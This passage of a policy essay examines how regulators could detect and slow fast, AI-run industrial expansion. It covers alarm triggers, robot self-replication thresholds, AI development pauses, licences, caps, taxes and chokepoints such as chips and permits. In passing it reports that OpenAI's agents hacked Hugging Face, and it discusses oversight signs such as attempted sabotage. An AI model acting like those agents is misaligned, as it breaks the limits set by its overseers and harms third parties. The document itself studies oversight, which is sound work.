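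The Federal Reserve data set that Soto and colleagues published in July covers only signs of growth, mostly of the AI build-out. It includes investment, chip production, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, layoffs, job openings, and productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Soto and colleagues would take a widening productivity gap between those industries as a possible sign of broader change. So far the trends have been fairly steady.

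Growth figures can also miss income from some of the most important companies. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official statistics miss most of the chip designer Nvidia's US income. This makes US growth look about 0.3 percentage points slower than it is, and the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

| Source | Growth signs | Dependence signs | Oversight signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Output, productivity, interest rates, energy, capital's share of income | Only hints, from supply chains and young workers' jobs | None |
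| Soto and colleagues | AI investment, chip production, firms' use of AI | None | None |
| Anthropic | Use of computing power | Share of research that AI leads | Actions blocked, transcripts flagged and read |
| Chan and colleagues (proposals) | AI's research ability, computing efficiency | Number of researchers, lists of what AI may do alone | Defects, time to discovery, attempted sabotage |

Neither public tracker includes robot output, machine-tool orders or any signs that oversight is slipping. The companies' figures and the proposed metrics cover AI research, so they would show nothing about the pump company. The pump company could cheaply produce similar measures of its own, starting with a list of the purchases its AI may make without human approval.

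### When robots replace themselves

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, offer a growth sign with a natural threshold. In their model, a population of humanoid robots that helps to build more humanoids changes at the rate

da/dt = a · (r · e^(Ka) − δ).

Here a is the number of working robots in billions, r is how many new robots each one adds in a year when there are few of them, and δ is the fraction that retire each year. K is positive if robots become more productive as they multiply and negative if they become less so, perhaps because parts run short. Production feeds itself when robots build replacements faster than robots retire:

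P = (r/δ) · e^(Ka) > 1.

If robots last ten years on average, δ is 0.1. With K at zero, each robot then has to add more than 0.1 robots a year, or more than one in its working life, for the robots' own production to outpace retirements. But if K were 0.1, the highest value tested in the uncertainty analysis, P would pass 1 once there were about 2.2 billion robots.

P rising above 1 would not be an emergency in itself. If P held steady at 1.2, with each robot adding 1.2 robots over a ten-year working life, the robots' own work would increase their number by 2% a year, doubling it in 35 years. For the number to double every year, each robot would have to add about eight. An overseer should therefore watch how far P is above 1 and how fast it is rising.

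Nobody has the data to calculate P today. Zaccone and colleagues would need to know how many robots factories make, how many retire, how many productive hours they work, what resources they use, and what share of the work of making robots is done by robots. That share would be the hardest to measure. Suppose a million robots assemble 500,000 new ones a year. If we credited them with all the work, r would be 0.5 and, with ten-year lives and K at zero, P would be 5. If they did only a fifth of the work, counting the work in mines, chip plants and power stations, r would be 0.1 and P would be 1.

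There is no proper count of humanoids. The model starts from an estimate of about 10,000 in 2025, although Denain and Rivière put that year's production alone at 16,000. This error probably matters little. Of the five uncertain inputs the researchers varied, the robots' working life affected the results most and the 2025 count least. Leaving out robot arms and other non-humanoid machines is a bigger problem, since they would probably do much of the work in a robot factory. The threshold is close to a truism, because any population grows when births exceed deaths, so it holds up better than the paper's dates for when robots might outnumber people, which vary widely with the assumptions.

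### Setting an alarm level

Suppose a regulator has enough inspectors for 1,000 automated plants and needs 18 months to hire and train more. If the number of plants doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/8), or about 4.8, in those 18 months. The regulator therefore has to start hiring when there are only about 210 plants, while nearly four-fifths of its inspectors are still free.

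In general, the trigger is the feared level divided by 2^(L/T), the growth factor over the lag L when the number of plants doubles every T months. If the official list of plants is six months out of date, L becomes 24 months, and the regulator has to act when the list shows 125 plants. The table gives the trigger for a feared level of 1,000 plants.

| Doubling time | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 18 months | Lag of 24 months |
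|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 707 | 354 | 250 |
| 8 months | 595 | 210 | 125 |
| 6 months | 500 | 125 | 62 |

The formula fails if growth speeds up after the alarm. If the number of plants began doubling every four months just as the regulator started hiring, there would be about 4,750 plants by the time the new inspectors were ready. Chan and colleagues describe how this could happen in AI research, where automating the last bottleneck would barely change the metrics but could cause a burst of progress. They also warn that many of their metrics measure only automation that has already happened. A cautious regulator would assume a shorter doubling time than the latest measured one.

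### False alarms and gaming

A trigger so far below the feared level will often give false alarms, because many young industries double every eight months for a while and then level off. Watching more signs also produces more false alarms. An indicator in the Stanford tracker that had stayed around its 2010 level would still have about a 5% chance of giving a strong reading. If all 12 indicators had stayed near their 2010 levels and varied independently, the chance of at least one strong reading would be 46%.

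A regulator could wait to raise an alarm until different kinds of signs all pointed to slipping oversight, which would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. Chan and colleagues, for example, would worry most if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were also increasing.

The regulator could also respond in stages. If 12 of the 18 months go to cheap preparation, such as writing job descriptions and planning the training, it could begin at 210 plants and decide a year later whether to pay for the rest. If growth had continued, there would be about 595 plants by then, and the remaining six months would be just enough. The regulator would have spent little on a false alarm if growth had stopped.

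Firms that dislike the response have a reason to stay below the trigger. An owner could split a company with forty plants into forty companies, or pay someone to click "approve" on every trade so that each one counted as involving a person. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies might understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations check the figures.

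Tests are harder to game than reports. A regulator could tell a plant, without notice, to run by hand for one shift or to halt a production line while an inspector timed it. Plants would lose some output, and some could not stop safely, but the tests would measure two things nobody publishes: whether staff can still run the plant without automation and how quickly they can stop a line.

### Who hears the alarm

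Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development has to come from inside AI companies. The most useful evidence is often the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate figures on AI's role in major decisions and on the use of computing power as highly sensitive, and suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a collapse of oversight at one company.

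The non-profit evaluator METR has already run into this problem. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures like these and report incidents, with about the same access as its own risk teams.

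METR and Stanford can publish a warning, but they can't stop anything. Directors have that power, though they might lose business by slowing down. A regulator with the power to act would be a better recipient, provided it heeded warnings even when an industry was booming and popular. Publishing the threshold for a warning in advance would make the warning harder to ignore, but it would also show firms which number to stay under.

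## Whether expansion could be licensed, capped or throttled

A regulator who is warned that automated firms are expanding too fast needs a way to slow them down. Under licensing, nobody may open an automated plant without permission. A cap sets a maximum number of plants, robots or megawatts. A throttle slows expansion without forbidding it, for example through a waiting period or a tax that rises with growth.

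Most of the detailed proposals apply to companies that develop AI models. Proposals for firms that would use those models to run factories are much vaguer, and few specify what would trigger a limit or who would enforce it. The pump company, for example, buys its AI from a developer. If governments stopped every developer from training new models, the pump company could keep the models it has and go on doubling every year.

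### Proposals to slow AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The frontier means the most capable models at any given time. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. Their reasoning, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

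After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman paused the company's training and said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to slow down together. Neither Altman's statement nor the letter is binding.

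The most detailed plan comes from Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model and could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do. Agencies would also block any model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

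The remaining principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. A fixed wait has more effect as this process speeds up. If a company needs nine months to build each model, a 90-day wait adds at most a third to that time. If AI could build a successor in 30 days, the same wait would cut the number of new models from about twelve a year to three. Companies might try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too minor to trigger it.

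Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a two-part newsletter essay, that Anthropic has voluntarily started a 14-day wait before staff may use a new model to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security work during that time. If models took 30 days to build, the wait would still allow eight a year. The company has also put off training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

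In September Amodei had also considered a cap on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh (2026), in the second part of *AI*, calls the result close to a licence to train. On the day Amodei's plan came out, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, without saying who would enforce them. Developers could raise the limits as they proved that their safeguards worked.

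Members of Congress have written several bills to restrict AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the strictest, by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would require the biggest developers to be able to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in some emergencies.

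The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which three representatives from both parties published on 19 November. It combines civil penalties with an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly would have expert agencies sort models into hazard levels within six months and set safeguards for each level, according to Kornbluh.

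| Proposal | Trigger | Enforcer | Sanction | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A significantly more capable model, or abilities that outrun safeguards | A government agency and licensed testers | No training or no release | Essay; Anthropic follows a milder version |
| Altman and Brockman | AI passing an agreed level relative to people | None named | None named | Essay |
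| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, or advanced AI without federal approval | A new Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases | Bill |
| Lieu and Moran | Certain emergencies | Department of Homeland Security | Order to shut the model down | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | A broken safety rule, or serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Civil penalties; order to stop the model | Outline |
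| Senate draft | An unsafe model | Federal government | No release | Draft |
| Kelly | A model's hazard level | Expert agencies | Liability for knowingly hiding serious risks | Framework |

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would instead set requirements by the size of the developer, with larger developers facing more duties, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Democrats take over both houses in January, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature, and he has resisted calls for more oversight. The government already has some power under existing law. Binder notes that it briefly put export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release.

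These measures could delay an industrial explosion by delaying the AI that would run it, but they would do much less once such AI was on sale.

### Licences for automated firms and plants

In a non-binding resolution in 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to draw up criteria for a register of advanced robots. It also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" who could owe damages. The Commission never proposed either measure.

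A law licensing automated firms would have to define which firms it covered. A rule based on the number of employees would miss an automated company that hired fifty people it didn't need. A rule based on the number of robots at a plant would be easier to apply, because an inspector can count them. For example, the law could require a licence for any site with more than 500 robots, though some owners would then build sites just under that limit.

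The law could also make a named person answerable for each firm. Britain did this for banks in 2016, after it had proved very hard to hold individual bankers responsible for the financial crisis. Regulators approve each senior manager, and the bank must record that manager's responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban managers who fail in their duties, and a manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to collapse can go to prison for up to seven years. A licence for automated firms could also limit how many companies one person may answer for, and require that person to pass the kind of comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies.

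Limits on what AI systems may own are easier to draft. The Ohio bill would bar them from owning property or serving as company officers, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting their ownership of assets and their participation in markets. These limits would keep a human owner within reach of the courts, but they would do little to slow growth. The pump company, for example, already belongs to human shareholders and still doubles every year.

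Limited staff at the licensing office can be enough to slow growth. If inspectors can approve 200 new plants a year, an industry with 1,000 plants can grow by at most 20% that year, and by only 10% once it has 2,000. Regulators would not need growth statistics for this, but politicians would have to resist companies that complain about the queue, and the agency would have to be much larger than the one that exists today. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the FDA's work on drugs.

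### How tight a cap would have to be

Suppose overseers can tolerate an industry growing by a factor of m before their response takes effect. Since growth during the lag is 2^(L/T), the cap has to satisfy

2^(L/T) ≤ m, which means T ≥ L / log₂(m).

For the pump company with four plants, m = 1.25 would mean that it had at most five plants when the inspector's order arrived. If overseers need two years to notice a problem and act on it, the doubling time must be at least 2/0.322, or 6.2 years, which limits growth to about 12% a year. The table gives the fastest growth that satisfies the formula, with the doubling time in brackets.

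| Oversight lag | m = 1.1 | m = 1.25 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% a year (1.8 years) | 144% (9 months) | 406% (5 months) |
| 1 year | 10% (7.3 years) | 25% (3.1 years) | 50% (1.7 years) |
| 2 years | 5% (14.5 years) | 12% (6.2 years) | 22% (3.4 years) |
| 7 years | 1.4% (51 years) | 3.2% (22 years) | 6% (12 years) |

OSHA used to take roughly seven years to issue a safety standard. An overseer that slow can keep up with growth of about 3% a year, close to the American economy's current rate. If an industry may grow by at most 25% during the lag before overseers respond (m = 1.25), the lag would have to fall below four months before they could allow the industry to double every year. Every month they cut from the lag lets them set a looser cap.

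A cap of 12% a year would still allow fast growth. Growth of about 10% a year between 1980 and 2010 was enough to transform China. Growing at 12% would also use little of an automated economy's output. In the one-industry economy used earlier to explain Binder's method, $44 of every $100 of output is left after the factories replace their parts and worn-out machines. Growing by 12% a year would take about $9 of that, leaving $35 for people to consume.

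However, a growth cap that applied from the start would amount to a ban. An automated sector that began at 0.1% of the economy and grew by 12% a year would take 35 years to reach 5%, assuming the rest of the economy stood still. If it doubled yearly, it would take less than six. It would make more sense to apply the cap only once the sector reached a size announced in advance, set low enough to allow for growth during the lag.

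The government would also have to decide what to count. Official figures on GDP by industry come out about three months after each quarter ends, and they don't separate automated plants from ordinary ones. Inspectors could instead count robots, megawatts or floor space at each plant, but firms could evade each measure in a different way. Firms facing a cap on the number of robots, for example, would buy bigger robots and run them longer.

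Singapore has capped the growth in its number of cars since 1990. Anyone who wants to register a car must first win a certificate at auction, and the government sets how fast the number of cars may grow. The limit was 3% a year at first and has been zero since 2018. A government could auction robot certificates in the same way. An especially productive firm could still double in size in a year by outbidding others, while the sector as a whole stayed under the cap. The cap would probably be harder to enforce on robots than on cars, which have number plates and use public roads, because a robot can be kept inside a locked building.

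### Data centres and smelters

Limits on new data centres are the closest thing Americans have to a cap on the AI build-out. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, and only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to reports collected in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Such measures include bans, megawatt limits, votes on the zoning of particular sites, and requirements that voters approve each project, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some were only advisory. Where a measure is binding, the local government enforces it by blocking the project when a developer applies to build.

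Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, land use and the economic effects of AI. They weren't trying to help overseers keep up with automated firms. But the votes do show that people will turn down an industry during a boom, which many advocates of a cap had reason to doubt.

In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a halt to new data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which one research group expects to cost about $3.3 billion.

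When governments have capped an industry, some of it has moved abroad. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with a small quota, and meanwhile developers built heavily across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. China has limited its aluminium smelters to about 45 million tonnes a year since 2017, and a company that wants a new smelter has to take over the quota of an old one. Chinese output levelled off near the limit, and Chinese companies began building smelters in Indonesia. But China still makes well over half of the world's aluminium, so the cap slowed the industry's growth without driving most of it away.

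### Taxes, reserved work and automatic halts

Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that governments tax robots that replace workers, partly to slow automation. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax the same year. South Korea took a smaller step, cutting a tax break for companies that invest in automation by up to two percentage points. The economist Lawrence Summers objected to Gates's proposal, arguing that nobody can say clearly which machines count as robots, since a ticket kiosk replaces a worker too.

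Economists who favour a robot tax mostly want to protect wages, so the rates they suggest are low. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best rate was between 1% and 3.7%. A tax meant to slow growth enough for overseers to keep up would have to be far higher. The pump company doubles every year by reinvesting all its earnings, a continuous growth rate of 0.69. If a tax takes a share τ of those earnings, the rate falls to 0.69 · (1 − τ), so slowing growth to 12% a year, a continuous rate of 0.11, would require a tax of about 84%. A 21% tax, the current federal rate on profits, would only lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to about 15.

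The 21% federal corporate tax rate overstates what the company would pay. Since 2025, American law has let firms immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment and many new factory buildings. A company that spent all its profits on robots and plants might owe the federal government almost nothing, so the tax system currently rewards the expansion that a throttle would discourage. A levy could instead exempt the first 12% of expansion each year and tax the rest steeply. It would fail to slow expansion if the company could borrow whatever the tax took, or if the government spent the revenue on more robots.

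Kulveit and colleagues want to keep people economically relevant as well as slow AI down. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in some fields, and taxing AI revenue progressively, partly to subsidise human participation in important industries. They present these as policy directions and don't specify tax rates, what would trigger the measures, or who would enforce them.

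Under Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, if the law reserved one task in five for people and workers moved freely to those tasks, output could grow fivefold before the economy ran out of workers. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point in a little over two years, and the rule would give overseers no extra time before then. But it would keep people inside the plants, where they could notice and report problems such as a strange smell.

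Kornbluh proposes that laws include default rules that take effect if officials miss a deadline. Congress did this in 1984, when it banned companies from burying certain hazardous wastes unless the Environmental Protection Agency issued standards by fixed dates. The agency largely met the deadlines. For automated firms, the default could be a halt on new plants until inspectors had finished checking the existing ones. Like an exchange's automatic trading pause, the halt would take effect without anyone first having to work out what had gone wrong. It would also give firms a reason to lobby for more inspectors, because slow inspections would cost them money.

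### Where a government could enforce a limit

An overseer can't watch every robot, so a limit would be easiest to enforce on something that automated firms need and few suppliers provide.

Advanced chips have the fewest suppliers. Only ASML makes the machines that print them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. The United States already restricts their export, but smugglers get some through, and Kornbluh writes that the Commerce Department delayed one smuggling case for a year. Limiting chips would be a good way to slow the development of AI but not the growth of factories, because if AI software keeps doubling in efficiency each year, the same chips can direct twice as many robots. To hold growth in robot labour to 12% a year through chips alone, a government would have to cut the number of chips in use by 44% a year.

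Limiting grid connections would affect factories more directly, since every plant needs power and utilities already make developers wait for it. But a firm can generate its own power. After Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new data centres around Dublin, several developers asked the gas network for connections so that they could run their own generators. To close this gap, a government would also have to control gas connections and large solar farms.

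The supply of precision gears is small enough that a quota on them would quickly limit how many robots firms could build. Denain and Rivière think gear makers could expand fast if demand jumped, so the quota would work less well after a few years. Most of today's makers are in Asia, so American or European officials could control only imports.

Construction permits may be the most practical way for the pump company's regulator to limit expansion. A factory is too big to hide, and the company can't open its next four plants without permission to build. However, local officials issue the permits, and they usually ask about traffic, noise and drainage but rarely about who will manage the plant. A company could also avoid most new construction by moving into an old car factory.

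Licensing, caps and throttling all weaken as automated firms become able to supply themselves. In the production web scenario, the firms eventually make their own materials, tools and power. A government would need to have its limits in place while the firms still had to buy these things from others.

### Competition between states and countries

The most serious objection to limiting expansion is that production would move to wherever the limits were loosest. Binder expects that if one American state regulated robots away, another would take the factories and the profits. If the United States gave up robots and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries gave them up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing them, and Binder thinks that "someone would say yes".

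If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years late produces a quarter as much as its rival. A cap puts a country further behind the longer it lasts. If one country held its growth to 12% a year while a rival of the same size doubled yearly, the rival would produce about three times as much after two years and 18 times as much after five. A single 90-day pause would leave a country only 16% behind, so Binder's objection is much stronger against a permanent cap than against an occasional pause.

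Delays on every new model would add up, though. Amodei puts the American lead over China in AI at six to twelve months at most. If Chinese companies didn't wait, a 90-day delay on each model would use up that lead in two to four models, unless American companies found other useful work to do in the meantime. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a British call for a global pact on the principle that people must always control AI, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). That principle is too broad to determine how many factories a country may build.

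The US debate is over whether states may set stricter rules than the federal government. Amodei and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. A single national limit on automated factories would at least stop firms from avoiding it by moving to another state, an advantage of Londono's position that has little to do with libertarianism. The risk is that Congress would override state limits and replace them with very little.

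A limit on what firms may sell in a country would still constrain firms that moved abroad, but only if they needed that country's customers.

### The cost of delay and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because AI could bring great benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. The same objection applies to a cap on factories. Binder estimates that even a tenfold rise in output would not quite give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. A tenfold rise would take a little over three years if output doubled yearly, but about 20 years if it grew by 12% a year. Most of the people waiting would be poor, and some would die from causes that money can prevent, such as dirty water.

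People who favour a cap can reply that people would consume more at first. In the one-industry economy, suppose owners would otherwise reinvest half of the $44 left over from each $100. People would then consume $22, compared with $35 under the cap, and the faster economy would take nearly three years to catch up. But after ten years, people under the cap would consume only about a third as much as people in the faster economy. So the case for a cap depends on it being temporary, or on uncontrolled growth carrying a serious risk of disaster. A government could also reduce the harm by exempting goods such as medicines and water pipes, but every firm would then have a reason to claim that it made them.

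David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects that licences protect the companies that already have them. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that testing and audits are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb, but that companies adapting many small models for particular businesses could not. A $5 million test would equal 0.01% of sales for a developer with $50 billion in sales, but half of sales for one with $10 million.

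Amodei's plan and the FRONTIER Act partly address this by covering only the largest developers or giving smaller ones fewer duties. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, so an exemption for start-ups leaves some of the models that worry them outside the rules.

Sacks was talking about AI models, but his charge applies more strongly to a cap on factories. New York City limited its taxis for decades, and by 2014 the right to run one cab sold for more than $1 million. If a government capped automated plants and gave the permits to their existing owners, the pump company would hold four valuable permits, and a safer rival might have to buy one from it. Auctions would send the money to the public, as in Singapore, though the richest firms would still tend to win. If permits expired after a few years and firms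 had to pass an inspection to bid again, the companies with the worst records would at least lose their permits to other firms.
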